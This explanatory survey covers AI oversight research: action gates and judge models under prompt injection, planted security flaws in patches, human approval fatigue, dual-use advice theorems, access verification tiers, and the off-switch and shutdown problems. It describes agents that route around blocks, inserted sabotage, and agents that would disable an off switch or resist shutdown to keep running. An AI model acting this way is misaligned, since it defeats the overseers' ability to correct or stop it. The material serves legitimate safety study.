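The overseer also needs a proven upper limit on η, but testing attacks gives only a lower limit. Ray tested one fixed alteration on 11 judges at a single threshold. It raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of them, including Gemma 2 9B, whose miss rate rose from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three were inconclusive. On these estimates, η is at least 20 percentage points for the eight affected judges, so by this method they could meet a 5% target only by blocking everything. The alteration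 doesn't affect a spending cap that an ordinary program checks, because the cap doesn't depend on the judge. Research on monitoring AI models that may be working against their overseers also uses the curve of misses and false blocks.

### Agents that react to being blocked

The curve describes a fixed stream of proposals, but agents can change what they propose after a denial. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, reports that denied agents look for alternative paths. The alternative may be harmless or another violation.

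Ray shows that this can change how much work an overseer must block to stay safe without changing the curve. For example, two agents might each make two proposals. For both agents, the first proposal is a violation half the time, and the judge gives every proposal the same score. If the gate allows the first proposal, the second is always permitted. If the gate blocks it, agent A's second proposal is still permitted, but agent B's is a violation half the time.

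A gate that must never miss a violation has to block the first proposal from either agent. It can then allow A's second proposal but must block B's. On average, it blocks 0.5 permitted actions for A and 1 for B. Without a gate, the two agents behave identically and the judge's curve is the same for both, so no amount of data from ungated runs could reveal this difference.

The overseer needs a model of how the agent responds to blocks in order to find the best policy. The gate should then weigh the future consequences of blocking as well as the current risk, and it may need to remember what it blocked. In a small example from Ray, a retry is a violation 60% of the time after a suspicious proposal, but 2% of the time after an innocent-looking one. The judge gives both retries the same score. When the chance of an unsafe outcome is limited to 5%, the best policy with memory blocks 0.55 permitted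 proposals on average, compared with 1.14 for the best fixed threshold.

Feedback can also break the assumption that a stricter gate never increases the loss, since a block may lead to a new violation. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives guarantees that do not need this assumption. To apply them to a gate, an overseer would still need to know what the agent does at each gate setting, which ungated runs do not show.

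Ray measured the overall effect by running a small, 7-billion-parameter agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes in each of three conditions. Every episode included a prompt-injection attack.

| | No gate | Heavy gate | Light gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 4.7% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Proposed tool calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The heavy gate stopped most of the attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by more than a quarter. The light gate reduced task completion only slightly, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant. The two gates used different judges as well as different thresholds, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of changing the threshold alone. Much of the heavy gate's reduction in completed tasks came in the 560 episodes of office work, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. In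 those episodes, the heavy gate blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Ray then repeated the 389 episodes from the three groups of tasks in which attacks had sometimes succeeded. In the comparison between the heavy gate and no gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. For the light gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes what agents do. Some of these successes may be due to chance, however, because the number of successful attacks without any gate fell from 45 to 38 between the two runs.

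### Adjusting strictness after each result

An overseer who learns the outcome of each action can adjust the gate during the work. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use this to obtain a guarantee that holds for any sequence of situations, including one an adversary chooses. The guarantee therefore does not depend on whether new violations resemble old ones or how the agent reacts to being blocked.

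At each step, the agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score U(a). One of the options is a baseline, a₀, which must be harmless, such as doing nothing. A panel of overseers also scores every option, and the system adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from that overseer's score for the baseline:

Δ(a) = |q₁(a) − q₁(a₀)| + … + |q_N(a) − q_N(a₀)|

The system chooses the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), where λ sets how cautious it is. It then observes the loss ℓ, which is 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless action in the simplest case, and updates λ:

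new λ = λ + s(ℓ − α)

Here α is the target violation rate and s is the step size. If α is 5%, each violation raises λ by 0.95s and each harmless step lowers it by 0.05s. Above some level L, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness, so the system always chooses the harmless baseline and λ falls again. Since λ can never rise above L + s, violations cannot keep exceeding their allowance. If λ starts at λ₀, no higher than L + s, the average loss over the first T steps is at most:

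α + ((L − λ₀)/s + 1)/T

With α = 5%, L = 2, λ₀ = 0 and s = 0.1, the limit is 26% after 100 steps and 7.1% after 1,000.

The proof requires the overseers' scores to distinguish every other option from the baseline. If they score a harmful action almost the same as the baseline, L may be very large, and the guarantee then takes a long time to become useful. The system must also learn each action's true loss, although a limited delay in learning it adds only a small term that shrinks over time.

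This guarantee limits the rate of violations but still permits some. Because λ falls after every harmless step, a long run of good behaviour makes the system less cautious. A low average over 1,000 steps is not enough if a single violation is unacceptable, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the high-effort patch. The low-effort patch was always clean and served as the baseline. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch, each seeing only four randomly chosen files from the project.

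The last column of the table, calculated for comparison, shows the share of problems that a system without overseers would be expected to solve if it chose randomly between the low-effort and high-effort patches, with the odds set to deploy the same share of flawed patches.

| Target | Flawed patches deployed | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
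| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always high effort | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The system kept close to its targets, as the theorem predicts. But it solved at most 1.2 percentage points more of the problems than random choice would, or about four out of 300. The overseers' scores therefore seem to have added little in this experiment, and most of the control came from the updates to λ. Those updates required knowing whether each deployed patch contained a flaw. The researchers knew because they had requested the flaws, but in ordinary use a hidden flaw might go undiscovered for years.

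The updates did help when conditions changed. When the share of sabotaged high-effort patches jumped from 20% to 80%, the system deployed flawed patches 6.1% of the time, against a target of 5%. A majority vote of the overseers, with a threshold that also adapted to past results, did so 18.2% of the time.

Overman and Bayati also tried the method on text-based games that score players' ethical violations. In one game, a 10% target produced a violation rate of 10.9%, compared with 21.5% without oversight, and the average reward fell only from 54 to 49.

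### How often people catch dangerous actions

The overseer of a deployed agent is often a person who clicks "approve" or "deny". Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are harmless. To measure misses, a research company working for Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the automated gate caught 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

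The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The study also did not compare how often people and the gate blocked harmless commands, so it covers only half of the tradeoff. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Other evidence suggests that people's attention declines. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones. They left 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the change.

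When a reviewer's attention is limited, asking them to review more actions can make a system less safe. In Turan's simulation, a reviewer judges the first 25 requests perfectly and becomes less reliable with each one after that. When the gate referred every action to this reviewer, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it referred only the most suspicious 64%. This result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in real reviewers.

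People also miss violations because approval requests contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in deployed products show only the raw command on a single line.

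Users seem to review more informative requests more carefully. They rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. Some of that difference may reflect disagreement about how to do the work rather than concern about danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupt the agent more often.

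## Advice that helps attackers as well as defenders

An AI system can also do harm by answering questions. The manager might ask how fraudsters disguise fake invoices so that she can recognise one, and a fraudster might ask the same question in the same words. A gate that cannot tell them apart must either answer both or refuse both, just as it must treat two payments with identical evidence alike. But the system can also choose what to say, and there might be an answer that helps people spot fake invoices without helping anyone make them.

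In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked whether there is always an answer that helps only a sincere person. They asked the model Claude Opus 5.5 how to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they posed as the likely target and said they wanted to be prepared, it listed tactics and sample remarks. They then asked for an answer that would help only a sincere person, and it recommended keeping notes and talking to a trusted colleague or manager. This advice seems more useful to a target than to a bully, but a sincere person may have needed the list of tactics.

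### The game and the three conditions

Mattsson and colleagues model the problem as a zero-sum game, in which a defender and an attacker choose at the same time and whatever one gains, the other loses. In an invented example, a firm's manager has time to check one of two accounts tonight, and a fraudster can attack one of them. The table shows the firm's loss.

| | Fraudster attacks the large account | Fraudster attacks the small account |
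|---|---|---|
| Manager checks the large account | €0 | €1,000 |
| Manager checks the small account | €3,000 | €0 |

A fraudster who knows which account the manager will check will attack the other, so the manager should choose at random. If she checks the large account with probability 3/4, the expected loss is €750 whichever account the fraudster attacks. With any other probability, one of the attacks would cause a larger expected loss. The fraudster's best strategy is to attack the large account with probability 1/4, which causes an expected loss of €750 whichever account the manager checks.

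The two figures match in every game of this kind. If A is the table of the defender's payoffs, and p and q are the probabilities with which the defender and the attacker choose their options, then:

max over p of (min over q of pᵀAq) = min over q of (max over p of pᵀAq)

The p that achieves the left side is the defender's best strategy, and the q that achieves the right side is the attacker's. Both players know the table but may be unable to compute these strategies. The AI can compute them and gives advice. Mattsson and colleagues prove that three conditions cannot all hold:

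- **Maximal helpfulness:** in every game, the advice lets the defender compute the defender's best strategy.
- **Non-maximal harmfulness:** in at least one game, the advice is not enough for the attacker to compute the attacker's best strategy.
- **No situational awareness:** both players receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations.

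Any two of the conditions can hold together if the attacker needs help. An AI that advises only the defender is maximally helpful without being maximally harmful. An AI that publishes the defender's best strategy is maximally helpful and treats both players alike. An AI that says nothing also treats them alike, and it does not help the attacker.

### How the defender's best strategy reveals the attacker's

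Suppose the AI publishes the advice "check the large account with probability 3/4". The fraudster can then work out how to attack in three steps:

1. Note which options the manager's strategy uses. Here it uses both.
2. Calculate the expected loss from each possible attack against that strategy, and keep the most damaging ones. Here both cost €750, so the fraudster keeps both.
3. Choose probabilities for those attacks that make the loss the same for every option the manager uses. If q is the probability of attacking the large account, then 1,000(1 − q) = 3,000q, so q = 1/4.

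In a large game, the hard part is finding which options the best strategies use. With 100 options, there are about 10³⁰ possible combinations. The published strategy identifies the right combination for both players, leaving only linear equations to solve. The proof covers almost all games, excluding only those with certain coincidental ties. Without such ties, the equations have exactly one solution.

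Hints or indirect wording do not help. If the defender can work out the best strategy from the advice, so can an attacker who is at least as good at computing, and the three steps then apply.

### What the attacker must be unable to do alone

If the attacker could find the best attack without help, the three conditions would still conflict, but not because of the AI's advice. The theorem is therefore interesting only if finding that attack from scratch is harder than solving linear equations.

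Both tasks take polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. They differ in how much faster they get when many processors share the work, which matters because the attacker in the theorem has many processors and little time. Many processors working at once can solve linear equations very quickly. Finding a best strategy from scratch is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time, and computer scientists conjecture that the hardest of these problems are inherently sequential, so extra processors do not speed them up much.

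That is a narrow gap, because ordinary software can solve quite large games of this kind. Mattsson and colleagues give a second version with a wider gap. A defender divides guards of different strengths between two targets, and an attacker with half the guards' total strength strikes one target. The attacker's best strategy is to strike the left target with probability 2/3 if the guards can be divided into two equally strong groups, and with probability 1/2 if they can't. Deciding whether an equal division exists is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can always do it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. But the defender's best strategy uses an equal division whenever there is one, so an attacker who sees that strategy can tell whether one exists by adding up the strengths of the guards at each target.

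### Who pays for shared advice

In the example of the two accounts, a manager who follows the published advice loses nothing by sharing it, because the expected loss is €750 whatever the fraudster knows. More generally, the defender's best strategy guarantees a minimum result against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy. Sharing the advice only removes what the defender might have gained from an attacker's mistakes.

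Defenders who never asked for advice are more exposed. Suppose a fraudster used to attack only large accounts, and the manager of another firm always checks the large account. That firm lost nothing, but once the fraudster has worked out the best strategy, the firm's expected loss is €750.

An AI that withholds help in even one game is not maximally helpful, so the theorem leaves open whether giving up a little helpfulness could prevent much of the harm. Mattsson and colleagues suggest that an AI might give only approximately correct strategies, but they expect competition between developers to discourage this.

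### Private and shared information

A second model quantifies the loss from sharing. The players can do the necessary computation but lack a fact that the AI knows. A treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the defender and the attacker each search one. If only one of them picks the right place, that player gets the whole treasure. Otherwise, each gets half.

Without advice, each player expects half the treasure. If the AI tells only the defender where it is, the defender always searches the right place. Half the time the attacker guesses right too and they share it, and half the time the defender gets everything:

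½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾

If the AI tells both players, both go to the right place and each gets half, so the advice does not help the defender. A vaguer public hint would not help either. The rules treat the players identically, so if they have the same information, neither can expect more than half.

Revealing only part of the information can work when the two sides need different facts. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely states, A, B, C and D. Only the defender's choice matters in A and B, and only the attacker's matters in C and D. In each state, the player whose choice matters has two options and only one wins, but the players do not know which one.

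| What the AI announces to both players | Defender's chance in A or B | Defender's chance in C or D | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The state, whatever it is | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The state if it is A or B, otherwise only "C or D" | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The selective announcement gives the defender all the useful information and the attacker none, even though both hear it. Similarly, the advice to keep notes about a hostile coworker is of little use to the coworker. It is unknown how often real questions have answers that help the defender while giving the attacker little or no help. Finding the best announcement can also be hard. Mattsson and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Conitzer, Deng and Dughmi that computing the best result a defender can get from public announcements is NP-hard, even in a restricted class of security games.

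### Attackers who want something other than harm

In a zero-sum game, the attacker's only aim is to hurt the defender, but few real attackers are like this. A fraudster, for example, wants money and would rather leave a well-protected firm alone than try to rob it and fail. Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that most interactions are not zero-sum, but chose zero-sum games because these allow precise definitions of help and harm.

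Without this assumption, information that helps the attacker may also help the defender. In another of their games, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker does not know which. The table shows what each side gets.

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | Defender 0, attacker −2 | Defender −10, attacker 3 |
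| Minor attack | Defender 2, attacker 1 | Defender 2, attacker 2 |
| No attack | Defender 3, attacker 2 | Defender 3, attacker 0 |

An attacker who knows nothing about the defender's strength does best with a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. If the attacker learns that the defender is strong, it does best not to attack. The defender's payoff then rises from 2 to 3, and the attacker's from 1 to 2.

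But an AI that always acts in the defender's interest makes the defender worse off on average. It will prove to the attacker that a strong defender is strong. When the defender is weak, the AI stays silent, so the attacker can infer the weakness and launches a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5. The AI could avoid this by committing in advance to say nothing about any defender's strength.

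Even private advice can leave the defender worse off. Mattsson and colleagues construct a game in which the defender's payoff falls from 3 to 2 because the attacker knows that the AI is privately helping the defender and changes tactics. So without the zero-sum assumption, helping one side no longer automatically conflicts with not helping the other, but good advice to the defender is no longer guaranteed to be harmless.

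### Telling defenders from attackers

The theorem no longer applies if the AI can give defenders different advice from attackers. It could encrypt the answer so that only a known defender can read it, or ask questions that a real target could answer more easily than an attacker. But attackers can invent experiences or behave well for a while, and Mattsson and colleagues expect them to do so whenever the advice is worth more than the effort. Automatic screening of requests also has limits. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to set but slow to solve.

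In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both expanded programmes that check who the user is. These programmes are mainly for cybersecurity, because a method for breaking into a system helps both criminals and the people who test its defences. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the risk therefore depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

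The difference in treatment can be very large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complied with advanced requests, such as ones for ways around a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% under the standard safeguards. For users approved for the "Blue" tier, which removes the safeguards around the model, it complied with only 2.0%, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available only in the "Red" tier, complied with 95.0%. The test did not measure how many approved users were really defenders. In November, OpenAI released a successor to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set.

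Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins | Organisations and individuals | None by default for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

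Individuals have to show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details, and those applying for Red Team Access also need evidence such as security certifications or past test reports. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Some requests, such as help with extortion, are banned in every tier. The safeguards may also block permitted work by approved users.

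Both companies also try to limit what approved customers can pass on to others. OpenAI forbids them to resell their access or extend it to outsiders. Anthropic lets a security firm with separate approval use its models on a client's behalf, but the firm may give the client only finished work that its staff have reviewed, not the models' raw output.

### What verification can and cannot establish

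A passport doesn't show what its holder intends to do. Within a tier, the AI may therefore still be unable to tell attackers from defenders, so the theorem applies there too. The companies partly compensate by monitoring how people use their access. Anthropic can withdraw access, and it generally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can detect misuse, although some organisations are exempt. OpenAI notes that it may have less information about the user and their purpose when a request comes through another company's platform.

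Verification makes the same two kinds of error as other gates. Suppose that, in the treasure game, the AI tells only verified players where the treasure is. It wrongly rejects the defender with probability f and wrongly admits the attacker with probability m, independently. Averaging over the four possible cases gives the defender's expected share:

¾ − (f + m)/4

If f is 10% and m is 20%, the share is 67.5%, compared with 50% when nobody gets advice. Verification helps the defender whenever defenders are more likely to pass than attackers, which is when f + m is less than 1. This condition depends on the treasure game's payoffs. If one admitted attacker could shut down a power grid, m would matter far more than f.

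Verification programs can reject real defenders. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explained that Anthropic might refuse an organisation because it could not confirm the organisation's identity, or because someone might divert the organisation's access or compel it to share that access. A small firm may therefore be limited to the standard safeguards because of the country it is in, and OpenAI acknowledges that such safeguards can block legitimate defensive work.

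Attackers can also bypass the check by stealing a verified user's account. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, individual users must have a hardware security key, a physical device, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. Restricted access has already failed at least once. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a few members of a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced its limited release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's source, they used it regularly but not for cybersecurity.

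Biology has the same problem, and SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test designed around it. The test sorts questions into those a model should always refuse, those it should answer only for verified researchers, and those it should always answer. The middle group contains 149 questions about research that is useful in medicine but could be misused. A model that gives everyone the same answers must either refuse these questions when verified researchers ask them or answer them for the public too.

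## Asking a human for help and obeying an order to stop

When the office assistant does not know whether a payment is safe, it can ask the manager. Each question takes the manager's time, so a useful assistant should need to ask less often as it gains experience. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when an agent can learn to do without help and still avoid irreparable disasters.

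### How often an agent has to ask

In one model, an agent faces T situations in sequence. In each, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the action the mentor would take. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of getting through all T situations is the product of the chances for the actions taken. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through them all minus the agent's. The agent never finds out how risky an action was, so it can learn only from the mentor.

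Plaut and colleagues assume that answers carry over to similar situations. Let μ(x, a) be the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's choice there. Then for some constant L:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Even with this assumption, if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows. This means that in some environments the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

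In the proof, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is split into equal sections. A coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each section, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking about one. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent faces a million situations and asks 1,000 questions. Each wrong action causes a catastrophe with probability 1 in 40,000 on average. But at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000.

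Ten thousand well-placed questions would have been enough here. But the proof uses more sections for a longer run, so that the sections always far outnumber the questions. The proof fails only if the agent keeps asking at a constant rate.

### When the questions can become rare

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. The agent has to know a set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's, and this set must have a finite "dimension" of one of two kinds.

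The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the candidates can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Suppose the manager approves every invoice below a limit the assistant does not know. Some limits approve a given invoice and others reject it, but no limit approves the larger of two invoices and rejects the smaller, so the VC dimension is 1. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are partly random, so that an adversary cannot concentrate them too heavily in one place.

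If an adversary chooses each situation exactly, the guarantee requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner. This dimension is infinite for invoice limits if amounts can be arbitrarily close together, because the adversary can always pick an amount between the largest approved invoice and the smallest rejected one.

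The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weights of candidates that disagree with the answers. It usually follows a candidate chosen according to these weights. But it also asks whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. If n numbers describe each situation, then apart from constants and logarithms:

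- the regret is at most T^(−1/(2n+1))
- the share of situations in which the agent asks is at most T^(−1/(4n+2))

Both fall to zero as T grows. The agent keeps making mistakes, but in situations increasingly similar to ones the mentor has handled, so the total risk shrinks.

The questions may become rare very slowly. With n = 1, a million situations reduce the upper limit on the share of questions by a factor of 10. With n = 10, they reduce it only to 72% of its starting value, and a tenfold reduction takes 10⁴² situations. An agent may ask less often than these limits allow. The theorem assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy, unlike the testers of Claude Code, who caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grew.

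The model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it does not count the harm of getting into a bad situation. An assistant that spends the last payment code on stationery causes no catastrophe, but afterwards even the manager could not use it to pay the rent. Plaut and colleagues posed this harder case as an open problem, asking whether an agent that gets only one attempt, in a world with irreversible actions, can earn nearly as much reward as possible while its questions become rare. They describe an earlier algorithm, by Maillard and colleagues (2019), in which the agent asks for demonstrations from its current state. In the worst case, both its regret and its number of requests grow in proportion to T.

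### When deferring is worth more than acting

Plaut and colleagues design an agent that follows the mentor's answers. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when an agent that chooses for itself would let a person overrule it. The agent aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

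Suppose a payment is worth +10 to the manager with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A manager who always decides correctly allows only the good payment, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, deferring is worth

0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.8

Deferring remains the best option until her error rate reaches 3/7, or about 43%. But whether deferring is best also depends on how confident the agent is. In the table, the error rate is fixed at 30%.

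| Agent's probability that the payment is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −8 | 0 | −0.8 | Switch off |
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 1.8 | Defer |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 5.7 | Act at once |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 7 | Act at once |

The agent defers only if it puts the probability that its action will turn out well between about 46% and 82%. If it is sure the action will yield +10, it loses 3 on average by deferring to this manager.

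Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. If U is the value of the action and π(U) is the probability that the person allows it, the advantage of deferring over the next best option is:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

If the person always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive if the agent thinks the action could be good or bad. An agent that is certain of U has no reason to defer unless the person always decides correctly. Not deferring is sometimes desirable. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

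People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the probability that a human allows an action of value U as π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. With β = 10, the manager wrongly stops the good payment 27% of the time but allows the bad one only 12% of the time. This raises the value of deferring in the first example from 1.8 to 3.4.

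Designers who try to secure obedience by making agents very unsure of themselves may make them less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, agents that were more uncertain than the evidence justified deferred more readily but produced less value, and the loss was greater when they had more actions to choose from. In the game, the person's decision is the agent's only source of information. If the agent had other sources, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

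Later versions of the game change what each player knows. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) both treat the players' private knowledge more carefully, and both find that an agent has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what an irrational person wants. Garber and colleagues (2025) let both sides hold private information and found that giving the person more information can make the agent less willing to wait, because a request for approval conveys information. For example, if the assistant asks only about invoices it has verified, the manager can infer from the request that the invoice is genuine. If it asks about all of them, she learns nothing from the request and may refuse a payment that the assistant knows to be good.

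### Why useful agents may interfere with the stop button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) drops the assumption that the agent aims to benefit the person. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is difficult.

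In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the probability of a press, not what would follow a press or the lack of one. The theorem concerns the agent's preferences between lotteries, which are sets of possible traces with a probability for each. It has six premises:

- Option set independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
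- Backward induction: the agent predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now.
- Indifference to attempted button manipulation: if two traces differ only in whether the agent tried to influence the button, it does not prefer either.
- Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries: moving probability between prospects that the agent ranks equally makes no difference to it.
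- Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Better chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher probability of X, with Y as the alternative.

An agent that meets these conditions will always try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers carrying on to shutting down, and will always try to cause a press if it prefers shutting down. By backward induction, the agent sees each option as a lottery between the two prospects. Given the two indifference premises, only the probabilities matter, so by the better chances premise the agent chooses the option that makes its preferred prospect most likely.

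This theorem doesn't cover the off-switch game, because disabling the button in that game changes what happens next. If the button works and the manager never makes mistakes, the assistant carries on only when the payment is worth +10. If the assistant disables the button, it also carries on when the payment is worth −20.

The second theorem shows that an agent will rarely be indifferent about the button. It keeps option set independence and transitivity and adds completeness, which means the agent must prefer one of any two lotteries or rank them equally. Under these assumptions, if the agent ranks X and Y equally, anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y. Suppose an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts in a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts in runs of the same length. Each short run can then rank equally with at most one long run, so the agent ranks at most 6 of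 the 36 possible pairs equally. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, which gives it a reason to influence the button.

Interfering with the button usually costs time or money, which might deter the agent. The third theorem shows why patience weakens this deterrent. In addition to the premises of the second, it assumes that only two things matter to the agent: how well it does at each step and when it is shut down. In a simplified version, the agent achieves i now and j later. It is patient if it would give up e now for a large enough gain later, and would not accept e more now at the price of a large enough loss later:

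(i − e, j + ke) is better than (i, j), and (i, j) is better than (i + e, j − le)

Completeness means that the agent ranks (i, j) either at least as high as (i, shutdown) or lower. In the first case, the agent prefers (i − e, j + ke) to (i, shutdown) by transitivity, so it would give up e now to prevent a shutdown. In the second case, it prefers (i, shutdown) to (i + e, j − le), so it would give up e to cause a shutdown.

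A patient agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If it cares only about the number of facts, it would also give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101 tomorrow. A more patient agent will give up more to prevent a shutdown, but an agent with no patience would be of little use for long tasks.

Training an agent to dislike interfering with the button would violate the third premise of the first theorem, but Thornley doubts this would work reliably. The agent might still talk people out of pressing the button or build a decoy, and nobody can yet check how general or how strong the learned aversion is. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, compares such technical limits to the time a train needs to stop, which no rule can shorten. The comparison is imperfect, because designers may be able to avoid the theorems' conclusions by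 building a useful agent that violates one of the premises.

### Agents that do not care how long they run

Thornley himself proposes giving up completeness. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), the agent has preferences between traces of the same length but none between traces of different lengths. Designers train this by giving the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing traces of the same length and keeping it from observing its earlier choices, so that it learns to choose the length at random.

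A deployed agent can rarely be certain how long it will run, so it chooses between lotteries that include several lengths. Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference between two prospects will not pay to make one likelier than the other. It follows that the agent will not pay to change how long it runs, a condition called neutrality. In this example, the agent cares only about paperclips, and resisting shutdown costs one paperclip:

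| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if it runs for one step | 1 (probability 90%) | 0 (probability 10%) |
| Paperclips if it runs for two steps | 3 (probability 10%) | 2 (probability 90%) |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, even though nobody wanted the agent's goal. The neutral agent compares its options separately for each length of time it could run, and in either case it makes one more paperclip by allowing the shutdown.

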